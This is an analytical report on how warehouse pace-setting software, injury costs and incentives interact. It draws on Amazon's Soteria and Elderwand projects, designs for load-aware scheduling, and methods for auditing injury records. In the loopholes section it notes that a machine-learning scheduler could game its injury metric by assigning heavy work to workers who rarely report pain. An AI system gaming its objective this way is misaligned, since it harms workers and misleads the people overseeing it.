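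**Lost later earnings** can be much larger than the medical bill. Workers' compensation aims to replace roughly half to two-thirds of lost wages, but Leigh and Marcin report an assumed rate of only 35% for people with a permanent partial disability. Suppose a picker who earned $40,000 a year can no longer lift and takes a job paying $32,000 for the next 20 years. At a 35% replacement rate, benefits cover $56,000 of the $160,000 in lost wages, and the worker loses the other $104,000.

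HSE assumes that managers rearrange the work for up to six months and then hire a replacement, which ends the employer's disruption. The injured person's loss can continue until retirement. About 16,300 people a year in Britain leave the labour market for good because of a work injury or illness, and these cases account for more than 80% of the government's costs from work injuries and illness.

Workers may leave the firm before their symptoms appear. Suppose each worker has a 70% chance of leaving in any year, and a disorder takes two years to develop. Of 100 people hired together, 30 are still there after one year and nine after two. At most nine of the 100 can become ill while still employed at the firm, however many of the other 91 become ill after leaving.

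Most workers who leave early will have suffered less damage, and some of it may heal. But a picker who moves from one fast warehouse to another keeps adding to the damage, and the last employer may have to pay any claim. The claims could even out between the two firms over time, but each would still have too little reason to slow down, because it would leave the other to pay for some of the injuries its own pace caused.

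Turnover costs the firm money because it must find and train new people. This cost gives the firm a strong reason to keep workers healthy when training takes months, but a much weaker one when a newcomer can follow a scanner's directions within a few days.

**Agency and contract labour** can separate the company that sets the pace from the one that insures the workers. A warehouse's software may set an agency worker's pace while the agency pays for workers' compensation. If the agency charges each warehouse for its own injuries, the warehouse still has a reason to slow down. But if the agency's insurance covers 20% of an injury's cost and the agency splits that equally among 20 clients, the warehouse that caused the injury pays only 1%. In the example, the warehouse would then choose 299 items an hour, almost the same as if it paid nothing.

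Self-employed workers usually have no workers' compensation, and HSE notes that they get no sick pay from an employer. A delivery platform that sets deadlines for self-employed drivers may therefore pay almost none of the cost when a driver is hurt, unless the driver can sue.

### The argument that wages already cover the risk

Some economists would object that the firm does pay for injuries, through wages. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that unpleasant work has to pay more to attract people. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen tested the idea in *The Value of Saving a Life* (1976) and found higher pay in occupations with a higher risk of death. W. Kip Viscusi and others have since used such pay differences to estimate how much extra pay workers require to accept a small extra risk.

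If wages fully adjust for the risk of injury, a firm that raises its pace must also raise wages enough to compensate workers for the extra expected harm. The injuries then cost the firm money even if nobody files a claim. A law that slowed the pace could leave workers worse off, because some would prefer the higher wage.

Even perfect bargaining would leave the firm not paying some of the injury costs, because workers have no reason to demand pay for costs that fall on someone else. In Leigh and Marcin's figures, workers' compensation and workers together bore 71% of the total, and other insurers and governments bore the rest. A firm that paid that 71%, partly through wages, would choose 243 items an hour in the example. That is much closer to 225 than 281 is, so the wage argument would be strong if its conditions held.

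The first condition is that workers know the risk. They can often see that mining or roofing is dangerous, and the best-known wage studies concern deaths, which are hard to overlook. The effect on injuries of picking 300 items an hour instead of 250 is much harder to see. Amazon's analysts had millions of days of data and still disagreed about it. A job applicant is unlikely to estimate it more accurately, and could ask for too much extra pay or too little.

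Workers also need a choice of employers. A picker can't demand extra pay for a fast pace if every warehouse nearby has the same pace, or if only one is hiring. Amazon's large share of US warehouse jobs suggests that workers in some places have little choice. The company's bargaining power will be weaker where shops, factories and other warehouses compete for the same workers.

Viscusi has argued that workers also learn about hazards on the job and quit if the risks turn out to be worse than they expected. This puts some pressure on employers, since a firm with a bad reputation must pay more or keep recruiting. But workers who learn about a hazard by injuring a shoulder are already hurt when they leave, and quitting doesn't make the old employer pay for the injury.

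The third condition, that the pace stays as agreed, is the hardest for an algorithmic manager to meet. A wage usually stays fixed for months, while software can change a worker's quota or fill a quiet spell with extra tasks within a day. Suppose the firm pays 20% of injury costs and workers bear the rest. Workers who expect a pace of 225 items an hour accept the job for an extra $20.25 a shift, which equals their expected loss from injuries. Once they have started, the firm raises the pace to 281. It gains $7.91 in output and pays $2.85 more for injuries, while each worker's expected loss rises by $11.39 with no increase in pay.

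Future applicants may hear about this, perhaps from the online communities that Cheon and Erickson studied, and ask for $31.64 a shift instead. The firm then pays the full cost of the faster pace, but it still has no reason to slow down once it has agreed the wage. After paying injury costs and wages for risk, it keeps $94.92 a shift. If it could convince applicants that the pace would stay at 225, it would keep $101.25. A firm in this position could gain from an enforceable limit on its own software, because workers would accept lower pay for a slower pace they could rely on.

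Warehouse wages probably include some extra pay for the obvious risks of the work. Wages are much less likely to restrain the pace, because the employer can change it after hiring and the resulting disorders may not appear for years.

### When the targets count only scans

A firm that paid the full cost of the injuries might still set too fast a pace if the people and software making daily decisions had other targets. The standard account of this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), concerns an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

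Suppose a worker has two tasks, and an extra minute of effort is equally tiring on either. On a fixed wage, the worker has no financial reason to favour one, and may willingly spend time on both. If the employer starts paying a bonus for the task it can measure, every minute on the other task costs the worker money. The worker will move time to the measured task and may stop doing the other altogether. If the neglected task is important enough, the employer does better with a fixed wage. This can hold even when the employer measures output accurately and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

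A warehouse picker who fetches a step stool to avoid an awkward reach scans nothing in the meantime. If that takes 30 seconds, the picker falls 1.7 items behind at a quota of 200 an hour and 3.5 items behind at 420. A higher quota therefore puts the picker further behind for each precaution, and the pressure to skip it comes from the threat of a warning instead of the promise of a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result applies less fully to workers than to their managers. A picker wants to avoid a painful shoulder, so will take some care even under a strict quota. A manager whose performance review depends on throughput per hour doesn't feel the strain. Scheduling software that maximizes only scans will cut any amount of recovery time to gain one more scan, unless its developers have set a limit.

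Making the firm pay has less effect if head office covers the injury bill and judges each building on its throughput. The building's manager then acts as if s were 0, even if the company pays for everything. Charging each building for its own injuries would give the manager a reason to slow the work, but also a reason to discourage workers from reporting pain. The company could instead put less weight on throughput when it judges managers, and accept some loss of output. Or it could change what the scheduling software counts, so that a heavy item from a high shelf no longer counts the same as a bar of chocolate.

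## Writing worker health into the scheduling software

Scheduling software scores possible plans with a formula, called an objective function, and carries out the plan with the best score. In a warehouse the score is usually some measure of output. Developers can make the software account for workers' health by lowering the scores of plans that risk injuring workers, by capping physical load, or by spreading the load more evenly.

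With an injury price, the software subtracts an amount for each injury that it expects a plan to cause. It looks for the plan with the highest

m × Q − P × E,

where Q is the number of items handled, m is the money the firm makes on each, E is the expected number of injuries and P is the injury price.

With an exposure limit, the software makes Q as large as possible, but only among plans in which

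Lᵢ ≤ C for every worker i.

Here Lᵢ is a worker's physical load over the shift and C is the ceiling. Load can mean lifts, kilograms or estimated tissue damage.

Load spreading leaves output alone. The software finds the largest possible Q and then, among the plans that reach it, chooses the one with the smallest value of

heaviest worker's load − lightest worker's load.

Suppose an urgent order for 50 heavy boxes arrives near the end of a shift. With an injury price, the order goes out if its profit exceeds the charge for expected injuries. With an exposure limit, only workers who are still below the ceiling can take the boxes. If there are none, the order waits, however profitable it is. With load spreading, the order always goes out, and the software assigns it to whoever has lifted least that day.

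Each design needs an estimate of how much strain a task causes, but research models still estimate this crudely. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of the field, scheduling models now weigh ergonomic risk alongside production time, but they assign each operation a risk score when engineers design the line. A worker's thousandth lift of the day therefore counts the same as the first.

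### Soteria's plan for faster picking

Amazon's Project Soteria tried a version of the exposure limit that capped predicted injuries instead of physical load. The company's leaders had asked for proposals that would not slow the work, so in 2020 the team combined a statistical model of pick rates with one of injury likelihood. For each level of injury likelihood, the team searched for the settings that would give a robotic warehouse the most picks a day.

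The Senate HELP Committee's appendix reproduces the result that pickers could go from 283 to 341 items an hour with the injury likelihood still at 0.5%, if seven other settings also changed.

| Setting | Current | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Items picked an hour | 283 | 341 |
| Unused unpaid time off per worker | 7.4 hours | 52.7 hours |
| Workers receiving warnings | 0.52% | 4.26% |
| Staffing, as a share of the maximum | 79% | 100% |
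| Voluntary time off per week | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Shelf fullness | 82% | 80% |
| Hours worked per day | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Social-distancing score | 90% | 92% |

Some of these settings look unrealistic. Amazon gave full-time workers 40 hours of unpaid time off a quarter, but the plan would work only if they had an average of 52.7 hours unused.

The plan also gives warnings to eight times as many workers, although the same team had concluded that suspending warnings reduced injuries. Presumably the extra time off lowered the predicted risk enough to leave room for changes that raised it. Under any limit on predicted injuries, software that can adjust many settings at once will use each safety improvement to speed up the work, leaving workers no safer than before.

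The limit applied to each worker's chance of injury, so more workers would still mean more injuries. Raising staffing from 79% to 100% of the maximum would add 26% to the site's injuries. If the model is right, output would rise by about 53%, so injuries per item would fall by 18%.

There are good reasons to doubt the model. Amazon's document describes the 0.5% as a daily likelihood, but at that rate the average worker would be hurt more than once a year, many times the recordable injury rate. The team may have mislabelled the period. More seriously, the plan relies on settings far from those in use at the time and on estimates the team itself called volatile. A careful firm would first make the changes that should lower risk, check that injuries had fallen, and only then consider a higher work rate. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

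### Elderwand's ceiling of 1,940 picks

Project Elderwand limited physical load directly. Amazon's ergonomists used a digital model of the human body to estimate the total compression on a picker's lower back over a ten-hour shift. They proposed a threshold of 22.5 meganewton-seconds, a measure of force multiplied by time. A picker reaches the threshold after 1,690 to 1,940 picks, depending on posture and use of the workstation's ladder.

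The ergonomists set the limit at 1,940, the lenient end of that range. The average picker in a robotic warehouse handled 2,398 items a shift in August 2021, and managers said some people exceeded 3,000.

A picker who makes 1,940 picks in nine hours of actual work averages about 216 an hour. Soteria's optimized rate for the same job was 58% higher. Some pickers told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon expected 350 an hour.

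To enforce the limit, the ergonomists planned to adapt Mind and Body Moments, a program that already interrupted work once an hour for 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises. Those short breaks had not produced any measured fall in recordable musculoskeletal disorders. The new version would check each picker's rate several times an hour:

1. After 30 minutes of picking, anyone working faster than 216 an hour could accept or decline a break long enough to bring their average back down.
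2. After another 15 minutes, anyone still too fast would see a message advising them to slow down.
3. After 15 minutes more, anyone still too fast would have to take a break, again long enough to restore the average.

At the network's average pace of about 266 picks an hour, a picker who declined the early break would have to stop for about 14 minutes after each hour of picking. Workers might hurry to earn longer breaks, so the plan imposed a break every 15 minutes on anyone on track to exceed about 3,000 picks.

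Amazon approved a preliminary test at one warehouse. The test was meant to measure disruption to operations and was too small to detect a change in injuries. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. The company then chose other ways to reduce ergonomic risk.

The tool failed, but that doesn't show whether fewer picks would prevent injuries. Amazon could instead have lowered the rates it expected, as the Senate HELP Committee points out. In a robotic warehouse, the software that sends racks to the picker could also cap the pick rate by delaying the next rack.

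### Two estimates of the benefit

The ergonomists predicted that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The limit also cuts picks by 19.1%, from 2,398 to 1,940, so they seem to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But the same document estimates that each extra 100 picks a shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. By that estimate, the limit would reduce risk by only 3% to 4%.

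The lower estimate doesn't measure injuries either. Each extra 100 picks adds 0.16 to 0.20 meganewton-seconds to the load on the back, or 0.7% to 0.9% of the 22.5 threshold. If load rises linearly with picks, picking accounts for only about 3 of the 22.5 meganewton-seconds at the limit. The rest presumably comes from being on one's feet all day.

A simple total of compression treats one hard pull as equal to several light ones. If tissue wears out through fatigue failure, the hard pull does far more damage, so an estimate of 3% to 4% is probably too low. The 19.1% figure would be too low if longer recovery made each remaining pick less harmful, and too high if much of the risk came from things other than picking.

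The difference matters because filling the same orders would take about 24% more picking shifts. Total injuries would stay the same if the risk per shift fell by 19.1%, but would rise by about 19% if it fell by only 4%.

Elderwand's ergonomists preferred their limit on picks to job rotation because rotation only spreads risk among more people. If the number of orders stays the same, the limit also largely spreads risk among more people, and its benefit likewise depends on the body's ability to repair itself.

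### A charge for each item

Either estimate can supply an injury price per item:

charge per item = cost of an injury × injuries per shift × rise in risk per extra item.

According to the Senate HELP Committee, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2022. An injury counted as serious if the worker lost time or moved to modified duties. In US injury rates, 100 full-time workers equal 200,000 hours of work, or 20,000 ten-hour shifts, so Amazon's rate was 0.00033 serious injuries per shift.

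There is no published cost per injury for Amazon's pickers. If each injury is assumed to cost $50,000, injuries cost $16.50 a shift. The table also uses $160,000, the lost wages in the earlier example of a picker who could no longer lift.

| Assumed rise in risk | Charge per item at $50,000 an injury | Charge per item at $160,000 an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% per 100 picks | 0.12 cents | 0.37 cents |
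| 0.9% per 100 picks | 0.15 cents | 0.48 cents |
| In proportion to picks | 0.69 cents | 2.2 cents |

At $20 an hour, the wage cost of a pick is about 8.3 cents. An injury price based on $50,000 would add 1% to 8% to the labour cost of each item. In the invented pace model, a firm that paid none of the injury costs chose 300 items an hour. Subtracting these charges would slow it to 297 items an hour at the lowest estimate and 279 at the highest.

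A charge will barely slow the line when one more item is worth much more to the firm than the charge. If a parcel that misses its truck costs $2 in refunds, a charge of 0.7 cents will never justify delaying it. The charge is therefore likely to have the least effect in peak season, when the pace is fastest.

The price also depends on an estimate that could have the wrong sign. Core AI's central estimate links slower picking to slightly more injuries. In this formula, that gives a charge of about minus 0.4 cents an item, so the injury term would make faster plans score better. The end of the margin of error most favourable to slowing down gives a charge of about 0.9 cents. While the evidence on pace is this uncertain, an exposure limit based on ergonomic research is a better way to control the overall rate, even though the right limit is also uncertain.

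An injury price is more useful for deciding how to handle particular items. Suppose, with invented figures, that the heaviest 2% of items do half the damage. An average charge of 0.69 cents then becomes 17 cents for each heavy item and 0.35 cents for each of the others. The 17-cent charge is twice the wage cost of a pick and could justify a lifting aid, a second person or a better shelf position.

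### Sharing out the heavy work

Load spreading is the easiest design to sell to a firm because it is meant to keep output the same. In *Enhancing Human–System Interaction in Order Picking Through Ergonomics-Based Decision Support*, Gaboleiro, Nunes and Gomes (2026) studied a Portuguese food retailer whose managers were worried about how many staff had limited work capacity. Of its 1,092 logistics employees, 519 had such a limitation at some point between 2017 and 2024, most often because of lower back problems.

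The retailer's system gave the next task to whichever picker was free, regardless of how much that person had already lifted. It also paid bonuses for speed. In a representative week, 18 pickers each handled an average of about 6,500 kg a day, but loads ranged from 2,660 kg to 13,770 kg.

Gaboleiro and colleagues wrote a program that first finds the largest number of tasks the pickers can finish in the time available. It then keeps that number fixed and minimizes the difference between the heaviest and lightest loads. In a test with ten pickers and 122 tasks, the program assigned 111 tasks and reduced the difference to 22 kg, with an average load of 5,738 kg.

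The test used computer-generated data based on the retailer's records. It treated all ten pickers as alike and didn't measure injuries. Because the program maximizes the number of tasks, it tends to favour short ones. The 11 tasks left over, which somebody still has to do, may be the longest.

Equal loads aren't always safer. All ten pickers in the test ended up above 5,000 kg, the range in which Bláfoss and colleagues found the most back pain among Danish warehouse workers. Their results also suggest that spreading the load could increase total pain. If one worker lifts 5,000 kg and another lifts 400 kg, the expected extra pain after work is 1.26 points for the first and none for the second. If each lifts 2,700 kg, the expected extra pain is about 0.98 points per worker, or 1.96 in total.

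The Danish data are too limited for this to be a forecast, but it is a reason for caution. Spreading the work should still help when it lowers everyone's load to a level the body can recover from.

### The Danish Ergorithm

Developers built the headset software in Danish warehouses to maximize productivity, without considering the working environment, according to *Når chefen er en algoritme* ("When the boss is an algorithm"), a project page from NFA, Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment. The project set out to change that and was scheduled to run until September 2026.

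*When the manager is an algorithm* (Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ergorithm, which gives each pallet a score between 0 and 1. Pallets of heavier goods stored close together score above 0.5, and pallets of lighter goods spread over a longer distance score below it. After a pallet scored at 0.8, the software might assign one scored at 0.2 to keep the worker's average at 0.5. The lighter pallet gives the worker's back some rest. It also involves more walking, so it can take about as long as the heavier one, and the worker can stay productive.

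In preliminary simulations, the Ergorithm distributed lifting more evenly between workers without reducing productivity. In focus groups, workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were good, because they were thinking about targets while the researchers were thinking about physical strain. A light pallet that requires a long walk may spare a worker's back but lower their hourly count. If the target still rewards only speed, workers may see recovery time as lost time.

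NFA also wanted the software to account for what each person had lifted on previous days. Elderwand's limit would have reset at the start of every shift, even after a week of heavy lifting.

### Rotation and its cost

Software can also spread load by moving people between jobs. *A Game-Theory Method to Design Job Rotation Schedules to Prevent Musculoskeletal Disorders* describes a program that matches workers to jobs by preference and skill. In its calculations, a few workers became over-fatigued without rotation, and rotation spread the fatigue more evenly. The program runs quickly enough for planners to recalculate the schedule when staffing changes.

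The evidence that rotation prevents injuries is still weak. *Assessing the efficacy of a job rotation*, the plan for a trial, notes that only four of the 16 studies in a 2015 review measured both physical exposure and musculoskeletal health. *Job Rotation and Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders* (2020) applied the fatigue-failure model to a case with real injury data and found that the benefit of rotation depends heavily on which jobs are included, and that higher-risk jobs drastically reduce it. *To Rotate or Not to Rotate* adds that rotation may lower the risk for some workers while raising it for others, and that there is little evidence from worksites.

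Rotation can also reduce output more than simulations suggest, because workers need training for their extra jobs. During Amazon's rotation pilot in Kent, packing rates fell by 16% to 17%, alongside the drop in picking. In one packing job, the share of hours worked by people at the earliest stage of learning rose from 3% to 18%. That group included new hires as well as cross-trained workers, so rotation probably caused only part of the fall in packing rates.

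For one shift, the Kent managers also tested a software rule that stopped assigning picking to anyone who had already done it for three-quarters of a shift. They concluded that more people needed training in both picking and packing. They then asked Amazon to lower the building's planned rates or let them book trainers' hours to a separate account. Without an adjustment like this, a manager who protects workers' shoulders can look less efficient for months.

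Storing items in better positions can reduce the physical load on workers instead of shifting it from one worker to another. *A Case Study on Optimization of Warehouses* (2021) presents software that plans shelf positions and picking routes together, under both economic and ergonomic constraints. Moving a heavy, popular item to waist height makes it easier for every worker to pick.

### Loopholes and how to close them

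Software that maximizes a score may do so in ways its developers didn't intend. If the injury price applies to recorded injuries, a site can reduce the charge by recording fewer of them. First-aid cases don't count as recordable, so decisions about treatment affect the total. The Senate HELP Committee says that staff at Amazon's on-site clinics delayed sending injured workers to outside doctors, and suspects that this kept some injuries out of the log.

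Machine-learning software could produce a similar result without anyone planning it. Soteria's injury model included sex, past injuries, willingness to see a doctor, and local poverty and unemployment. The team had noticed that women were more likely than men to report injuries. A scheduler trained on such data could give the heaviest work to people who rarely report pain, and the predicted number of injuries would fall while the real number stayed the same.

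Developers should base the scheduling software's penalty for injury risk on the estimated damage from each task, not on workers' personal characteristics. They can calculate that damage from the weight of the load, the height of the lift and how often it is repeated, then check the estimates against injury reports and, preferably, confidential pain surveys run by people outside the company.

A firm can also reduce its expected injuries by hiring stronger people and turning away anyone with a bad back. Such hiring makes it easier to meet a limit like ACGIH's, which measures force as a share of the workers' own strength. A limit based on a fixed reference population closes this loophole. Elderwand's load estimates covered 90% of a mixed group of men and women by height and weight, so the ceiling would have stayed at 1,940 even if a warehouse had hired only its strongest applicants. Adjustments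 for individuals, such as someone returning from an injury, should only lower the ceiling.

A firm can get around any cap on the load a worker builds up over months by replacing workers faster, because each new hire starts at zero. Its software could give heavy shifts to newcomers and replace them as they approached the cap. Turnover at Amazon has regularly reached 150% a year, according to the letter that opened the Senate HELP Committee's investigation. That implies an average stay of about eight months, too short for many slow-onset disorders to appear. An injury price has the same weakness if it covers only current employees. The software should apply the price when the load occurs, and the firm should track injuries among everyone it hires, including those who leave.

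A limit on picks ignores weight, just as a quota does. The software could also move a picker who reaches the limit to packing, where the count starts again. A single running total of estimated damage to the worker's body across all tasks would prevent both problems. The quota also needs to be well below the limit, or the software could push slower workers up to it.

Load spreading can equalize workers' loads without making them safe, since the loads are perfectly equal if everyone lifts 12,000 kg a day. An average can also hide extremes, because an Ergorithm score of 0.5 could come from alternating the heaviest pallets in the building with the lightest. Load spreading therefore also needs exposure limits on both the day's total and each pallet.

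The three designs work better together. The software could maximize

m × Q − k × D, with Dᵢ ≤ C for every worker i,

where Dᵢ is a worker's estimated tissue damage, D is the total for all workers and k is the charge per unit of damage. If several plans scored about equally well, it would choose the one with the most even loads. The charge would encourage better handling of heavy items, and the ceiling would hold even when a late parcel was expensive. But the firm would still choose k and C, and could change either one in the week before Christmas.

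## Auditing pace and injury

An outside auditor could find out whether a firm has loosened its own limits to get through a busy week, and whether the pace was already injuring people before then. The employer's log of recordable injuries, the obvious place to start, is a poor guide to musculoskeletal disorders.

### Injuries that never reach the log

Many injuries go unrecorded because workers never report them. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked warehouse and delivery workers about recent injuries. The delivery workers had told their employers about 81 of 96 muscle and tendon injuries that came from a particular event, but only 123 of 249 cases of pain from their ordinary duties. GAO recruited most of them through advocacy groups, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. The difference makes sense, though, because a worker whose shoulder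 has ached for months may not know when the injury happened and may think of the pain as part of the job.

Because of this difference, the number of injuries in a log can fall while the actual number rises. In an invented example, a warehouse brings in robots, and injuries from accidents fall from 100 a year to 50 while cases of gradual pain rise from 100 to 160, raising the total from 200 to 210. If workers report each kind as often as GAO's delivery workers did, the employer hears of 134 cases a year before the change and 121 after it.

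Injury rates reported by workers can differ widely from official ones. For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers recruited through Facebook advertisements. Of those who had worked there for a year or less, 31.6% said they had been injured at work. Amazon's official rate for 2022 was 6.7 recordable injuries per 100 workers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey included bruises and small cuts, newcomers get hurt more often, and injured people may be more willing to respond.

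Injuries that workers didn't report explain only part of the gap. About 64% of the injured workers said they had told a supervisor or the company. If that share holds for newcomers, the newcomers reported about 20 injuries per 100 workers, three times the official rate. Some of the difference will be minor injuries that Amazon could properly leave out of the log, and some may be injuries it should have recorded. The survey can't show how many of each there were.

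Amazon's on-site clinics may have treated some of the missing cases as first aid, which employers don't have to log. The Senate HELP Committee describes a Texas warehouse where OSHA found 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022, only 7% of which Amazon had listed as recordable. More than half of the injured workers had visited the clinic at least twice. Under 2024 OSHA guidance, treating the same injury more than once is medical care, even if each visit involves only first-aid measures, so some of those cases may have belonged in the log.

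A safety specialist told the committee that staff were supposed to do everything they could to keep workers from going to a doctor. The committee also published a 2022 training slide that seems to recommend putting injured workers on light duty only on the day of the injury. Light duty normally makes an injury recordable, but not if it lasts only for that day. A company that followed this advice could keep a lawful log that makes its warehouses look safer than they are.

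Amazon says there is "no truth to the notion" that it discourages workers from reporting injuries or seeking outside treatment. It also says it documents every injury internally, however small, so its internal total should be well above its recordable count. In Gutelius and Pinto's survey, 53% of the workers the clinics had treated called the experience good or excellent, but 22% of those who went said staff had discouraged them from seeing an outside doctor.

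The committee counted at least 20 Amazon sites with record-keeping violations since 2022, including one in New York that left out 11 injuries in about six weeks. Amazon calls the violations "one-off clerical errors". The 20 sites are a small share of Amazon's more than 1,000 warehouses, but nobody knows how many of the others would have passed the same check.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, note that OSHA used to audit a random sample of employers' injury returns and found few errors. But it compared each return with the employer's own log, so it would not have caught an injury missing from both. They also cite research showing that employers report amputations accurately and are more likely to misreport chronic problems such as carpal tunnel syndrome. If two similar warehouses have the same number of fractures but one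 records far fewer strains, an auditor should therefore examine that warehouse's log more closely.

### The records an auditor needs

To judge whether a pace injures workers, an auditor has to link the pace the software set to injuries that often appear months later.

| Records | Why the auditor needs them |
|---|---|
| Items handled per hour, by worker and task | A building's average hides its busiest people and hours |
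| Required rates, with the date of every change | To separate a pace the software imposed from one workers chose |
| Item weights, shelf heights and gaps between picks | To estimate the load on the body |
| Warnings and dismissals | Fear of discipline may do harm of its own |
| All injuries, including first-aid cases, by task and length of service | To tell a dangerous task from a building full of new starters |
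| Contact details for people who have left | The worst affected may have quit |

The last row is easy to neglect. An auditor who interviewed only current staff would miss the people who had quit. Gutelius and Pinto also heard from 307 people who had quit Amazon warehouse jobs. Of these, 12% left mainly because of injury or ill health from the work, and another 18% left mainly because of the workload or pace.

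Getting the records may be the hardest part of an audit. The Senate HELP Committee asked Amazon about its quotas, discipline and internal studies of speed and injury. In 18 months, the committee received 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. An auditor with less power than a Senate committee would probably need a legal right to the data, similar to the right in New South Wales, Australia, to inspect digital systems.

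Collecting data for an audit could make surveillance worse. In GAO's survey, 48 of 54 warehouse workers said monitoring technology made it harder to work safely most or all of the time. If an audit required wristbands that track posture and fatigue, an employer could use the readings to discipline slow workers or get rid of anyone who seemed likely to be hurt.

Much of an audit needs no new monitoring, because the firm already times every scan and often knows each item's weight and location. It mainly lacks data on force and posture, which depend heavily on the task. An auditor can measure these in a few dozen volunteers over a few days and apply the results to everyone who does the same job, much as the poultry researchers did with forearm sensors.

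Linking pace to later injuries means following individual workers. The auditor could keep the key that matches names to records, and show the employer results only for groups large enough that no one can be identified. Zanoni and colleagues call for binding rules on whether employers may use data on individuals or only on teams, and on which outsiders may see it. Workers would be sensible to refuse the sensors unless the law also bars employers from using audit data to discipline them.

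### From the exposure check to a correction

The auditor can then estimate the load from the records. Suppose a warehouse requires workers to lift an 8 kg box four times a minute over a full shift. If all other conditions are ideal, the NIOSH lifting index is 0.77, so the task passes. But the scans show that in December workers lift seven times a minute for most of the shift, which raises the index to 1.57. An auditor who checked only the official quota or the yearly average would miss the problem.

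The auditor can also test the software by running a past day's orders through it and changing one setting at a time. This would show, for instance, whether a lower quota gives pickers more recovery time or whether the scheduler fills that time with other tasks. It wouldn't show how people respond, so the auditor still has to watch the real work.

The next step is to compare sites, but public data aren't detailed enough for this. In the California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (2026), 44 plants with permission to run faster evisceration lines had higher injury rates than 91 other plants in every year from 2017 to 2023. Regulators began granting the permissions only in 2018, so they can't explain the gap in 2017. In 2023, repetitive small movements accounted for 17% of production workers' recorded injuries at the plants with permission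 and 8% at the others, which is consistent with a link to pace. However, the data don't include line speeds or work rates, and the department warns that plants with good safety programmes may simply record more of their injuries.

An auditor with a company's own records could compare injuries on the same task at warehouses with different required rates, or follow warehouses before and after their targets changed. If strains rose where targets went up and stayed level elsewhere, permanent differences between the warehouses couldn't explain the rise. An influx of new hires might still explain it, so the table includes length of service.

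The next step is a test slowdown, in which the firm lowers the required rate for some workers and the auditor measures the result. A short test can't rely on injury counts. The union coalition's estimate for Amazon's warehouses is 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers a year. At that rate, a site with 1,000 workers would average about 16 in three months, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 9 to 24. A 20% reduction would prevent about three injuries, too few to distinguish from chance.

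Pain is common enough for a trial to detect a change in it. Nearly half of the workers in Gutelius and Pinto's survey reported moderate or severe leg, knee or foot pain from their work in the previous three months. If 500 randomly chosen workers had a lower quota and 500 others kept the old one, a difference of about seven percentage points in the share reporting such pain would probably be more than chance. Workers would know which group they were in, which could affect their answers, so the auditor should also measure physical load.

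If the slower pace helps, someone needs the power to order the firm to keep it. The order should specify a result, such as a lifting index below 1 in every month, because a firm told only to lower its quota could speed up the conveyor instead. US regulators rarely issue such orders. GAO found that only 11 of the 2,506 violations OSHA cited at warehouses and delivery companies from 2018 to 2023 concerned ergonomics, and the employers contested all 11. OSHA can also send employers a letter that describes an ergonomic hazard and suggests remedies, but as of April 2026, GAO was still waiting for evidence that regional offices were checking whether employers had acted on these letters.

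The fines are small, too. OSHA's maximum for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024. In the invented pace model, slowing from 281 items an hour to 225 costs the firm a net $5.06 per worker per shift. With 1,000 workers on shift each day, slowing down would cost the firm $16,000 in just over three days, so a one-off fine would be cheaper than complying. A penalty that grew every day until the warehouse passed a second check would give the firm a stronger reason to comply.

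### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor hired by the firm has a reason to be lenient, because a firm that dislikes the findings can hire someone else next year. The nearest evidence concerns Amazon's own staff. One clinic employee in Kentucky told the Senate HELP Committee that managers reworded injury records to deflect responsibility from the company, and several safety workers described pressure to keep recordable injuries low. These are individual accounts and don't show how an outside auditor would behave, but an auditor who depends on the same managers for a contract would face similar pressure.

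A regulator could weaken that pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all large warehouses. It could also send a second auditor, unannounced, to repeat a random sample of the audits. Giving workers' representatives the full findings would make it harder for a firm to hide a bad result.

Public inspectors don't depend on the firm for fees, but there are few of them. OSHA had an average of 878 inspectors in 2023, including 250 who specialized in health hazards, the category that includes the causes of musculoskeletal disorders.

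### Do inspections reduce injuries?

Nobody appears to have tested whether audits of algorithmic managers prevent injuries. The best substitute is research on ordinary safety inspections, but their effect is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace just after a serious accident. Injuries tend to fall after such a spike even without an inspection, so researchers can mistake the decline for an effect of the inspection.

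California avoided this problem by inspecting some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state had not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26%. Together, those figures mean the average claim cost about 18% less, perhaps because inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs, sales or wages.

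They used compensation claims because inspectors often make employers keep better injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous. Levine writes that in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled.

The researchers didn't have the list from which California had drawn the workplaces, so they had to find their own comparison group. Because the study was therefore not quite a randomized trial, a Department of Labor review rates its causal evidence as moderate.

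A federal programme came closer to choosing workplaces by lottery. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and where a local office couldn't inspect them all, software picked some at random. Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives a more cautious estimate of 3% for the effect of being picked for inspection over four years. A difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. One reason for the lower figure is that about 20% of the workplaces picked were not inspected in those years, while 24% of the others were.

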